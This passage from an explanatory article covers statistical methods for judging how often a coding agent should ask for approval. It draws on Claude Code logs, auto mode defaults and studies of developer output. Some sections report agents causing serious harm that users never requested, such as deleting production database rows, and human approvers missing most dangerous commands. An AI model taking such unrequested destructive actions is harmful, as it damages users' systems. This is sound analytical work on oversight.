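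Users also create gaps in the log by keeping the same settings. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all checks. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules covered practically any command. By contrast, Anthropic starts sessions in Manual mode by default for organizations with its HIPAA configuration, named after the US health privacy law. For users like these, the log may contain only one of the two actions. Other people's records can substitute for theirs only if the groups are comparable, which is doubtful when people chose the settings themselves.

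### Choosing a question the log can answer

An analyst can keep the target policy within the logged policy's support by replacing any action the agent never took in a given situation with the one it always took there. Bonvini and colleagues describe a similar rule for medical and social programs. In the example, the rule turns "always act" into "act on routine steps and ask on risky ones", which has a value of 0.75. The company gets a reliable estimate for a policy it could ship, but still doesn't know whether the questions on risky steps are worth asking.

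Another option is to drop the unsupported steps and report results for the rest. On routine steps, acting scores 0.9 and asking scores 0.7, but these steps make up only half of the agent's work. Bonvini and colleagues warn that if analysts use estimated propensities to choose which cases to keep, the question they are answering depends on the sample. Using propensities recorded by a gate avoids this problem.

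Kennedy's approach is to shift the odds of the logged action instead of fixing what the agent does. If $p$ is the logged probability of asking, the new probability is

$$q = \frac{\delta p}{\delta p + 1 - p},$$

where $\delta$ multiplies the odds. With $\delta = 1.5$, a 25% chance becomes 33% and a 50% chance becomes 60%. A probability of 0 or 1 stays the same, so the new policy never does anything the logged policy didn't.

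With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent in the example would ask on a third of routine steps instead of half, and still on every risky step. The value rises from 0.70 to 0.717. The weight on any one step can't exceed 2, however rare the action, but the weights still multiply over a long task. Kennedy recommends trying a range of $\delta$, which gives a curve of values. In the example, the curve climbs toward 0.75 as $\delta$ approaches zero and the agent stops asking on routine steps.

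Halving the odds of asking cuts the number of questions in the example by only 11%, from 75 to 67 per 100 steps. Kennedy also cautions that such results are often more descriptive than prescriptive. The curve shows how outcomes would change if the company loosened its policy gradually, but not which commands should stop triggering a question.

### How far can assumptions narrow the range?

If the company needs an answer about the unsupported steps, an analyst can report a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value into a part that the log supports and a part that it doesn't. Any standard method can estimate the supported part. If every outcome lies between $\ell$ and $u$, the width of the range for the whole value is

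$$(u - \ell)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a \in \mathcal{U}(X)} \pi(a \mid X)\Big],$$

which is the range of possible outcomes times the share of the target policy's decisions that lack support. For always acting, this is $1 \times 0.5$.

A range can be enough to choose between policies. Suppose a policy always acts on routine steps and acts on 10% of risky ones. Only 5% of its decisions lack support in the log, so its value must be between 0.72 and 0.77. Always asking has a value of 0.65, so this policy is better whatever happens when the agent acts on risky steps. But if the company measures minutes lost, there may be no natural maximum, and the worst case is then unlimited unless someone sets a cap.

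The range shrinks if the analyst assumes that the actions users approved would have turned out the same without the question. Suppose users refused 200 of the 500 risky requests, and 140 of the 300 approved actions went well, ignoring the interruption. Then only the outcomes of the 200 refused actions are unknown, and the range for always acting narrows to between 0.59 and 0.79. The assumption doesn't depend on whether users read the requests carefully, but it fails if the question prompted them to do something useful first, such as making a backup.

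Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar situations have similar average outcomes. If $\mu(x)$ is the average outcome of acting in situation $x$, and $d$ measures the distance between situations, they assume

$$|\mu(x_1) - \mu(x_2)| \le L\,d(x_1, x_2).$$

Suppose each step has a risk score, and acting succeeds 80% of the time at a score of 0.4, the highest at which the agent ever acted. With $L = 1$, the success rate at a score of 0.6 must be between 60% and 100%. With $L = 2$, it could be as low as 40%. If we also assume that success never becomes more likely as risk increases, the upper limit is 80% in both cases.

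The smoothness assumption has to be weak enough to be true. Khan and colleagues tested their ranges on a biological dataset converted into an OPE problem with missing support. With 10,000 records and no smoothness assumption, the range contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 99% of runs. With $L = 3$, it did so in 97%. With $L = 1$, it never did, because the model fitted to the supported data violated the assumption. An analyst can detect such a violation in the supported data, but can't check whether outcomes are equally smooth where there are no data.

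Smoothness also depends on how the analyst measures similarity. The text of a command is a poor measure of it, because in a shell one extra space can turn a command that empties a build folder into one that deletes everything in the project.

An assumption can also be so strong that it determines the conclusion. If the analyst assumes that acting on a risky step never goes better than asking, the upper limit for always acting falls from 0.95 to 0.75. That assumption alone guarantees that always acting can't beat the policy that asks only on risky steps.

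### Pooling logs from several versions

Different versions of a product may fill each other's gaps. Suppose an old version asked before every risky step and a later one acted on all of them, with 500 risky steps in each log. Neither log is enough to compare the two actions, but in the combined log each action has an average probability of 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues at Cornell therefore divide by the average logged policy:

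$$W = \frac{\pi(A \mid X)}{\pi_{\text{avg}}(A \mid X)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{avg}}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j n_j\,\pi_j(a \mid x),$$

where version $j$ contributed $n_j$ of the $n$ records. This balanced estimator is unbiased if the average policy has support, even if no single version does.

If the analyst instead uses the propensity from the version that produced each record, adding a log can make the estimate worse. One of their examples has one record from a policy close to the target and one from a very different policy. The variance of ordinary IPS is 64.27 with both records and 4.27 with only the first. The balanced estimator's variance works out to about 12.4 with both, so discarding a log can lower the variance even when the weights are better.

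Agarwal and colleagues also assume that every policy faced the same mix of situations and that outcomes didn't change between logs. Software releases often break these assumptions. Logs from before and after Anthropic made auto mode the default may also differ in the model, users and tasks. If acting went better after the switch, it may be because the model improved.

### Steps just above and below a threshold

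A fixed threshold can provide a comparison. If the agent asks whenever it estimates the risk at 0.20 or more, steps at 0.19 and 0.21 are probably much alike, but the agent acted without asking at 0.19 and asked at 0.21. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea by averaging the logged policy's probabilities over a small neighborhood of each situation. The average probability of asking is 0 or 1 far from the threshold and 0.5 at the threshold. The method compares outcomes where both actions occurred nearby and corrects for the remaining differences in situation.

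The comparison can support a small change in the threshold. Suppose 60 of 1,000 steps have a risk between 0.20 and 0.22, and near the threshold, acting succeeds 5 percentage points more often than asking. Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.22 would then increase the average success rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Narita and colleagues used the method on data from the online marketplace Mercari, which offered coupons to customers chosen by a fixed rule. They predicted that offering coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost.

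To evaluate policies far from the threshold, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference between two actions is the same in every situation. In the 1,000-step example, acting is 0.2 better than asking on routine steps and 0.3 worse on risky ones. The method would measure the 0.2 advantage, apply it to every step and estimate 0.85 for always acting, as the faulty regression did.

The comparison also requires that nothing else changes at the threshold. If the agent also switches to a more careful model at a risk of 0.20, the analyst can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the model. Rules based on small counts are also less useful. If an agent starts asking after three blocked actions in a row, the closest sessions where it didn't ask had two, and those sessions may have been going noticeably better.

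### Asking people what would have happened

Another source of evidence is human judgment about the action the agent didn't take. A reviewer could look at a risky step where the agent asked and estimate the chance that acting would have gone well. Researchers call this counterfactual annotation. It takes fewer resources and is safer than letting the agent act, but it produces an opinion rather than an outcome.

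Adding these judgments to the log as new records would be a mistake. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) gives an example with two equally common situations, one where the reward is always 1 and one where it is always 0, so every policy has a value of 0.5. If reviewers annotate only the first situation and the analyst adds their correct judgment as a new record, that situation appears twice as often as the other, and the estimate for a new policy becomes 2/3.

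Tang and Wiens instead split each record's weight between what happened and what the reviewer predicted, so that the total weight of each situation stays the same. With two actions, equal weights and an annotation $g_i$ for every record, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\pi(A_i \mid X_i)\,Y_i + \pi(1 - A_i \mid X_i)\,g_i\big].$$

If the annotations are right on average, the estimate is unbiased even for actions that never occur in the log, but a systematic error in the annotations biases it. Suppose acting succeeds on 30% of risky steps, but reviewers believe it would succeed on 50%, and they judge routine steps correctly. The estimate for always acting is then 0.70 instead of 0.60, which makes it look better than always asking, which it is not.

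Annotating a decision in the middle of a long task is harder because the reviewer has to predict how the rest of the task would go under the target policy, which nobody has seen in use. Tang and Wiens tested several kinds of annotation in a simulator of sepsis patients, where total rewards lie between −1 and 1.

| Use of annotations | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.113 |
| Perfect annotations added as new records | 0.128 |
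| Perfect annotations, with split weights | 0.013 |
| Predictions for the logged policy instead of the target | 0.070 |
| The same predictions after a correction fitted to the log | 0.028 |

The simulator generated these annotations, so the results don't show how well people would do. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, participants stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reviewers who know what they are looking for would probably do better, but they could also tire.

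CANDOR uses the judgments more cautiously. Mandyam and colleagues compare three ways of adding annotations to a doubly robust estimator and recommend using them only to fit the outcome model, so that the weighted correction relies entirely on real outcomes. They prove that the estimate stays unbiased even with biased annotations, provided the propensities are correct and the logged policy has support. In the original example, overlap was weak because the agent acted on only 10% of risky steps, but the 50 real outcomes would still correct the reviewers' optimism and bring the estimate back to 0.60 on average. If the agent never acted on a risky step, support is missing and the guarantee doesn't apply. The log then has no real outcomes to correct the reviewers' optimism, and the estimate is 0.70 again.

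In a simulation of a program that encourages walking, Mandyam and colleagues found that biased annotations increased errors much more than noisy ones did. They also used hospital records of other patients' treatment to estimate the results of potassium treatment for patients with kidney disease. OpenAI's o1 model wrote 100 annotations by predicting how patients would have responded to other doses. CANDOR's recommended estimator had the smallest error, and the weighting method of Tang and Wiens had the largest. Some of the doses were rare in the log, so the hospital experiment mainly tested weak overlap.

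Reviewers' judgments and simulated users' answers are most useful for deciding which policies to test live. Randomizing some check-ins would produce real outcomes, though a company may reasonably refuse to do that for the most dangerous commands.

### What should an evaluator report?

The most useful figure to publish beside an estimate is the share of the target policy's decisions that lack support, broken down by type of step. In the invented example below, every figure is a percentage of all the target policy's decisions.

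| Type of step | All decisions | The agent never did this | The agent did this less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Edit files | 30% | 0% | 3% |
| Delete files | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Use a new deployment tool | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 4% | 4% |

If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the unsupported 4% of cases can change the average by at most 0.04. But all of those cases involve deletions and deployments, where mistakes may do the most harm. The estimate could therefore be useless for judging the risk of losing a database, even if it is accurate for the overall success rate.

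The share without support in the log also grows when the analyst evaluates whole tasks instead of single decisions. If each decision independently has a 4% chance of lacking support, 56% of tasks with 20 decisions contain at least one that does. After the first such decision, the log may not show what situation the agent would be in.

If the propensities are correct, one minus the average weight estimates the unsupported share. In the 1,000-step example, the weights for always acting average 0.5, so half of the decisions lack support. For whole tasks, the analyst averages the products of the weights. That average can also be low because the log happens to miss rare, enormous weights, so it's better to compute the share from the logged policy's rules where possible.

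The evaluator should also give the worst-case range and state the assumption behind any single estimate. For a policy of always acting, the evaluator would report a range of 0.45 to 0.95, note that the log has no examples of the agent acting on a risky step without checking in, and give an estimate of 0.70 if the reviewers' judgments are right.

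## What if users chose their own level of autonomy?

Some users let their agent act without asking, while others approve every command. Their combined logs include cases of the agent acting and cases of it asking, but these users chose their own settings. If people who grant more autonomy are more skilled, work on easier tasks or mind mistakes less, their results would differ from other people's even if the setting had no effect. A variable that influences both the choice of setting and the outcome is called a confounder.

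Weighting can't correct for a confounder that the log doesn't contain. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that an outcome model can't either, so the doubly robust estimator is also biased. A larger log narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

There are many candidates for such variables. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) describes a University of Chicago study of people who use the code editor Cursor. Developers accepted the agent's edits about 6% more often for each standard deviation of experience. Schulz suggests that more experienced developers may be better at directing agents, more confident in judging the results, or working on better-defined tasks. Any of these could also affect how a session turns out.

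### How expertise can make autonomy look beneficial

The best evidence on skill comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated the user's expertise at the task from each transcript, on a five-point scale. Each user prompt led to about 5 agent actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert session.

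Expert sessions also succeeded more often. The study counts a session as a verified success if a model judges that the user got what they wanted and there is hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. By this standard, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. The comparison is between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation.

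Anthropic doesn't attribute the higher success rate to the longer runs of actions. The action counts measure how much work users handed over per prompt, not how often the agent stopped for approval. But suppose experts also choose automatic approval more often. In the invented example below, 30% of expert sessions and 15% of novice sessions succeed, whichever mode the user picks.

| User | Mode | Sessions | Successes |
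|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Automatic | 400 | 120 |
| Expert | Manual | 100 | 30 |
| Novice | Automatic | 100 | 15 |
| Novice | Manual | 400 | 60 |

Automatic sessions succeed 27% of the time and manual ones 18%, although the mode doesn't affect any user's chance of success. If automatic approval lowered every user's chance by 3 percentage points, automatic sessions would still look better, at 24% to 18%.

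If the log doesn't record users' expertise, weighting with the overall propensity of 0.5 gives the same misleading 27% for a policy of always using automatic mode. When expertise is recorded, we can weight with separate propensities for automatic mode, 0.8 for experts and 0.2 for novices, which gives the correct estimate of 22.5% for either mode.

Adjusting for recorded differences can change an estimate a lot. In Anthropic's raw figures, experts had 140% more actions per prompt than novices. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up in expertise went with 9% more actions per prompt, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert.

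A company could add ratings like these to its logs, but it should base them on earlier sessions. The model based its expertise ratings on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. All of these can depend on how the session went and how often the agent checked in. If a user looks more expert because automatic mode gave them fewer chances to make mistakes, adjusting for the rating distorts the comparison. The success measure comes from the same transcript and counts explicit thanks or confirmation as evidence of success, so part of the link between expertise and success may come from how people write.

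Expertise may also change the effect of autonomy. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of expert sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novice ones. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If experts can fix an unsupervised agent's mistakes, an estimate that is correct for experts could still be wrong for novices.

### Do people who use automatic approval get more done?

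In its August 2026 post announcing auto mode as the default, Anthropic reports that adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). It attributes this to the lack of interruptions, which lets tasks run longer. That is plausible, since an agent does no work while it waits for approval.

The post doesn't describe the comparison group or period, or say whether the figure adjusts for how much these users shipped before. Without such an adjustment, selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose busy developers ship two pull requests a week and others ship one, in any mode. If 60% of auto mode users are busy, compared with 28% of the rest, auto mode users average 1.6 a week and the rest 1.28, which is a gap of exactly 25%. (These shares are invented.)

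*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) shows how a company can do better with the same kind of data. It covers Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Busy developers were indeed more likely to try Copilot CLI. Those who had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none, after adjusting for seniority, earlier use of AI tools and colleagues' use.

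Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore compared adopters with a prediction of their own output, rather than directly with everyone else. They took developers who used either tool in the week of January 5, 2026, and predicted how many pull requests those developers would have merged without it, using 15 months of earlier data and the output of developers who never used either tool. Adopters merged 24% more than predicted over the next 115 days, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers applied the same method as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025, and found a difference of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero.

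The Microsoft study estimates the effect of starting to use a command-line agent, while Anthropic's figure concerns how people run an agent they already have. The similarity between 24% and 25% is therefore no evidence that Anthropic's figure is right. But an analyst could apply the Microsoft study's design to auto mode.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each developer's weeks with one another. Developers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. This comparison removes lasting differences between people, such as skill, but the researchers note that weeks of heavy use may have had lighter tasks. A user who turns on auto mode whenever the work is routine would create the same problem.

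Anthropic's 25% figure shows that auto mode users in this group did not ship less than the users Anthropic compared them with. Estimating how much a user's output would change after switching would require a design like Microsoft's.

### Are automatic sessions safer?

The second production comparison in Anthropic's post measures harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale, as deleting rows from a production database would. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level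 Anthropic tested.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions, and has other evidence for this, including its experiment with paid testers. It also says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic's documentation suggests Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and auto mode for long tasks, which is one reason for caution about Anthropic's figures of 6.3% and 2.4%. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will more often involve a production database that the agent could damage. Suppose that, in either mode, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions with access to production systems and in none of the other flagged sessions. The rates would then be 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for automatic ones if 63% of the flagged manual sessions and 24%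 of the flagged automatic ones had such access.

The groups may also have differed in their models and employers. Auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic launched it on March 24 as a research preview for the Team plan and didn't make it generally available until July 10. At launch it required an administrator's approval and a newer model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. It reached the Pro plan partway through the comparison, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). Manual sessions may therefore have used older models more often, and those models could make more mistakes. But if the people who turned auto mode on early were less careful than average, the figures would understate its advantage.

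Restricting the data to flagged sessions adds another problem, because the company wants to know how often harm occurs in all sessions:

$$P(\text{flagged and harmful} \mid \text{mode}) = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{mode}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged, mode}).$$

Anthropic reports only the last term. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, there would be 6.3 flagged harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 7.2 in auto mode. The ranking reverses if the pipeline flags automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If it flags them less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage grows. The post gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate the actual difference or its uncertainty interval.

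Manual approval doesn't reliably prevent serious, unrequested harm, which occurred in a noticeable share of flagged sessions where a person was approving actions. This conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

It is always possible to name a variable that the log lacks. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong its influence would have to be to overturn the result. Namkoong and colleagues use a model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, which limits how much a hidden variable can affect the choice. Let $e(x,u)$ be the probability that a user chooses automatic mode, given recorded features $x$ and unrecorded features $u$. The model assumes that for any two users with the same $x$,

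$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,\big(1-e(x,u)\big)}{e(x,u')\,/\,\big(1-e(x,u')\big)} \le \Gamma.$$

$\Gamma = 1$ means that nothing unrecorded affects the choice, while $\Gamma = 2$ means that one user's odds of choosing automatic mode can be up to twice those of another who looks identical in the log. For each value of $\Gamma$, the analyst computes the best and worst results consistent with the data, and increases $\Gamma$ until the conclusion no longer holds. Namkoong and colleagues call that value the design sensitivity.

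In the example with experts and novices, automatic sessions succeeded 27% of the time and manual ones 18%. If the mode had no effect, 225 of the 1,000 sessions would have succeeded in either mode. Users chose automatic mode in 135 of those, or 60%, and in 365 of the 775 failures, or 47%. The ratio of the odds is

$$\frac{135/90}{365/410} \approx 1.7,$$

so the result can't survive a $\Gamma$ above 1.7.

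A hidden cause this weak could explain the gap only if it perfectly predicted which sessions succeed, because Rosenbaum's model doesn't limit how strongly the hidden variable affects the outcome. Expertise predicts success much less well, and it creates the same gap in the example only because experts' odds of choosing automatic mode are 16 times those of novices.

The same calculation for Anthropic's 6.3% and 2.4% gives a $\Gamma$ of about 2.7, ignoring chance and differences in flagging. Access to production systems would need a stronger link to the choice of mode, an odds ratio of 5.4, because 90% of sessions with access end without serious harm in that scenario.

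Namkoong and colleagues advise asking people who know how the decisions are made which values are realistic. The effects of recorded variables can also be used for comparison. In the Microsoft study, the strongest predictor of trying Copilot CLI was use by colleagues under the same senior manager, which at its highest level multiplied the odds by about 3.2. A busy record of pull requests multiplied them by 1.3. Trying a new tool is a different choice from picking a permission mode, but these figures suggest that 2.7 would be a strong but not implausible influence.

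### Hidden causes over many decisions

Small biases accumulate when a hidden cause affects every decision in a task. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a toy example, adapted here to check-ins. Half the tasks are easy and always succeed, and half are hard and always fail, whatever the agent does. At each decision point, the agent acts without asking with probability 0.55 on easy tasks and 0.45 on hard ones, and the log doesn't record which tasks are easy. This corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of only 1.5.

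| Decisions per task | Estimated success if the agent never asks | Estimated success if it always asks | True success of either policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

Trajectory weights give these estimates no matter how large the log is. After 20 decisions without a question, nearly all the remaining tasks are easy. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that if hidden causes can affect every decision, an estimate from logs is almost always open to doubt.

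Estimates are more reliable if a hidden cause affects only one decision. The paper's medical example is a doctor who decides whether to give antibiotics on arrival, partly from information that nobody records, and then follows standard protocols. The paper derives a bound for this case and tests it in a simulator of sepsis patients, with a hidden cause of strength $\Gamma = 5$. The finding that early antibiotics help held up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each weighted outcome by $\Gamma$, supported the finding only up to 1.75. Beyond about 10 steps, too few records matched the policies being evaluated.

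A user who picks a permission mode at the start of a session resembles that doctor, as long as the product then follows recorded rules. But Claude Code users can change the mode at any time, and Anthropic has added an option to switch to auto mode from some approval prompts. A user who switches because the session is going well makes a second choice for unrecorded reasons. To avoid treating the switch as a new decision, an analyst can estimate the effect of the starting mode and count later switches among its consequences.

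*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends this work to choosing a policy as well as evaluating one. But these bounds only describe how much a hidden cause could matter. To remove its influence, an analyst needs variation in mode that doesn't come from users' choices.

### When the default changes

A company creates such variation when it changes a default. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) applies instrumental variables, a standard tool of economics, to logged decisions. An instrumental variable shifts the choice but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. A new default can qualify because the company picks the date and the affected plans, and many users keep whatever mode they get.

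On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using the product through the API or a cloud provider stayed on Manual mode by default. Users who had already set a default kept it, though Anthropic said they might get a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. An analyst could compare the change in outcomes on the Team plan with the change on the Enterprise plan over the same weeks. The figures below are invented.

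| Plan | Sessions in auto mode, before and after | Pull requests per user per week, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 20%, then 70% | 4.0, then 4.4 |
| Enterprise | 20%, then 20% | 5.0, then 5.2 |

Output rose by 0.4 on the Team plan and by 0.2 on the Enterprise plan, so the analyst attributes 0.2 to the new default. Only half of Team sessions changed mode, so the effect of auto mode on those is

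$$\frac{(4.4 - 4.0) - (5.2 - 5.0)}{(0.7 - 0.2) - (0.2 - 0.2)} = 0.4$$

pull requests per user per week. It doesn't matter that Enterprise users shipped more to begin with, because the calculation uses only changes.

The result applies only to people who use auto mode because it is the default. It excludes users who had pinned Manual mode, for example to protect a production database, and users who had already chosen auto mode themselves. People who follow defaults are the right group to study when a company is deciding on a default, but the estimate would be a poor guide to what happens if the company removes Manual mode altogether.

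The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Without the new default, output would have changed by the same amount on both plans. An analyst can check whether the plans moved together in earlier months, but not whether they would have continued to.
- The default affects outcomes only through the mode. On August 7, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), those calls no longer counted toward usage limits. Existing auto mode users on these plans could therefore do more work before reaching their limits, and their extra output would look like an effect of the default.
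- Nobody moved away from auto mode because it became the default. A user who disliked the change enough to pin Manual mode, but would otherwise have tried auto mode later, would violate this.
- The same kinds of people stay on each plan, and one group's mode doesn't affect the other's work.

Users who had pinned a mode before the default changed can serve as a comparison group. They were on the same plans and had the same new features, but the default didn't change for them. If their output also jumped in mid-August, something other than the default was probably responsible. The analyst should keep those who later accepted the prompt to switch, because dropping them would bring self-selection back in.

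The rollout also allows smaller comparisons. According to Anthropic, the new default arrived in an earlier version of Claude Code on macOS and Linux than on Windows. A user's first session after upgrading to a version with the new default started in Manual mode, and later sessions started in auto mode. The two modes can therefore be compared for the same person on the same version, but each person has only one manual session, and people may use their first session after an upgrade to try things out.

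New data no longer allow the main comparison, because by late November 2026 Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default on every plan and provider in recent versions. Organizations with the HIPAA configuration still start in Manual mode, but they are an unusual comparison group. An analysis would have to use logs from between the two changes.

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the August 2026 change. The closest published work is the Suproteem Sarkar study that Schulz describes, which examined what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way of working. Organizations that already used Cursor merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend in organizations that didn't use it. The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise significantly.

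Sarkar chose organizations that were using Cursor before the agent existed, so firms that joined because of the agent can't account for the result. But the estimate compares only 24 organizations with eight others, according to the trade publication LeadDev. The default also changed from having no agent to having one, a much larger step than reducing check-ins. Since the comparison organizations didn't use Cursor, the 39% includes the effect of any other improvement to Cursor during the same period.

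## How can check-in frequency be randomized in a working product?

Anthropic's new default in August 2026 changed how often many users' agents checked in, but only once and for all kinds of commands together. A company can vary check-in frequency continuously, and separately for each kind of command, by randomizing some of the agent's choices between asking and acting.

The closest tested design is the micro-randomized trial, which comes from mobile health. An app randomizes each person again at every eligible decision point, often hundreds of times, and records the probability it used. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the design with apps that prompt people to walk more or to log what they eat. As with an agent's check-ins, a well-timed prompt helps, but people who get too many become annoyed or stop noticing them.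 Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind on an agent's check-ins.

Because a random draw picks the action, a user's expertise can affect whether the agent asks at a given step only through things the log records. Every eligible step also has support, since both actions have a known, nonzero chance of occurring.

### The effect of one more question

A micro-randomized trial estimates how one prompt changes what happens soon afterward. Statisticians call this the causal excursion effect, because it compares two brief departures, or excursions, from the policy the trial was using. For an agent, the comparison is between asking and acting at decision point $t$, after the agent has followed the randomized policy up to that point:

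$$\beta(t,s) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_t(\bar A_{t-1}, 1) - Y_t(\bar A_{t-1}, 0)\;\big|\;I_t = 1,\ S_t = s\big].$$

Here $\bar A_{t-1}$ is the agent's earlier choices, as set by the random draws, $Y_t$ is an outcome measured soon after the step, and $I_t = 1$ means the step was eligible. $S_t$ contains only the circumstances the analyst wants to distinguish, such as the type of command. If the analyst leaves $S_t$ empty, the effect is an average over all eligible steps.

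The measured effect of a check-in depends on how often the agent checks in during the trial. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule that sends a prompt every other day with one that sends four a day. Under the busier schedule, people may have stopped paying attention, so one more prompt could have almost no effect. Similarly, a trial in which the agent asks at half of all steps measures the effect of a question on a user who is already answering many others. Users might answer more carefully if the agent rarely asked.

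For yes-or-no outcomes, *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead of their difference. It also covers outcomes that take longer to appear. For example, if the outcome is whether the user reverses anything in the next hour, the analyst has to specify what the agent does at the later decision points in that hour, such as "ask now, then act at the next three steps". Each of those later steps multiplies the weight by another factor. If the agent acts with probability 0.5 at each step, the factor is 2, so three steps multiply the weight by 8.

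### How the estimator works

Boruvka and colleagues introduced the standard estimator, weighted and centered least squares, in 2018. For a check-in trial, it would work as follows:

1. Keep only the eligible decision points.
2. Choose a reference probability of asking, $\tilde p(S_t)$, that depends only on $S_t$. The overall share of steps where the agent asked is a reasonable choice if $S_t$ is empty.
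3. Weight each record by the reference probability of the action taken, divided by the probability that the gate recorded.
4. Fit a weighted regression of the outcome on some background variables $Z_t$, such as the user's recent reversals, and on the centered action $A_t - \tilde p(S_t)$.
5. Compute standard errors that allow for correlation among records from the same user.

In symbols, the regression chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize

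$$\sum_{i,t} I_{it}\,W_{it}\,\Big(Y_{it} - Z_{it}^{\top}\alpha - \big(A_{it} - \tilde p(S_{it})\big)\,S_{it}^{\top}\beta\Big)^2,$$

where $S_{it}$ includes a constant, so that $\beta$ is a single number when the analyst wants only the average effect.

The earlier example of 1,000 decision points shows why the weights matter. The agent asked with probability 0.5 on routine steps and 0.9 on risky ones, and its raw success rate was 0.16 lower when it asked than when it acted. With a reference probability of 0.7, a risky step where the agent acted gets a weight of $0.3/0.1 = 3$, and a routine step where it acted gets $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. After weighting, routine and risky steps each make up half of the records where the agent asked and half of those where it acted. The success rates are again 0.65 for asking and 0.60 for acting, so the estimated effect of asking is +0.05. Adding the type of step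 to $S_t$ splits this average into −0.2 on routine steps and +0.3 on risky ones, and these separate estimates are much more useful for designing a policy.

Qian and colleagues explain that, with centering, the estimate of $\beta$ converges on the right value even if the model of the background variables is wrong, as long as the model of the effect itself is correct. This matters because an agent's history is too complicated for any regression to describe correctly. Good background variables only make the estimate more precise. If the trial has fewer than about 50 users, Qian and colleagues recommend a further correction to the standard errors.

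### What two trials of phone prompts found

HeartSteps was a 42-day trial of an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Five times a day, at times each person had chosen, the app sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to stand up or stretch with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. In Qian and colleagues' analysis of 37 participants, a suggestion increased the step count by about 14% on average, but the 95% interval ran from slightly below zero to 31%.

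That average doesn't show how steeply the effect declined. The estimated effect in HeartSteps fell from 66% on the first day to 16% by the middle of the trial, and the fitted line reaches zero after about four weeks. A company that tested check-ins for only a few days could likewise overestimate their long-term effect.

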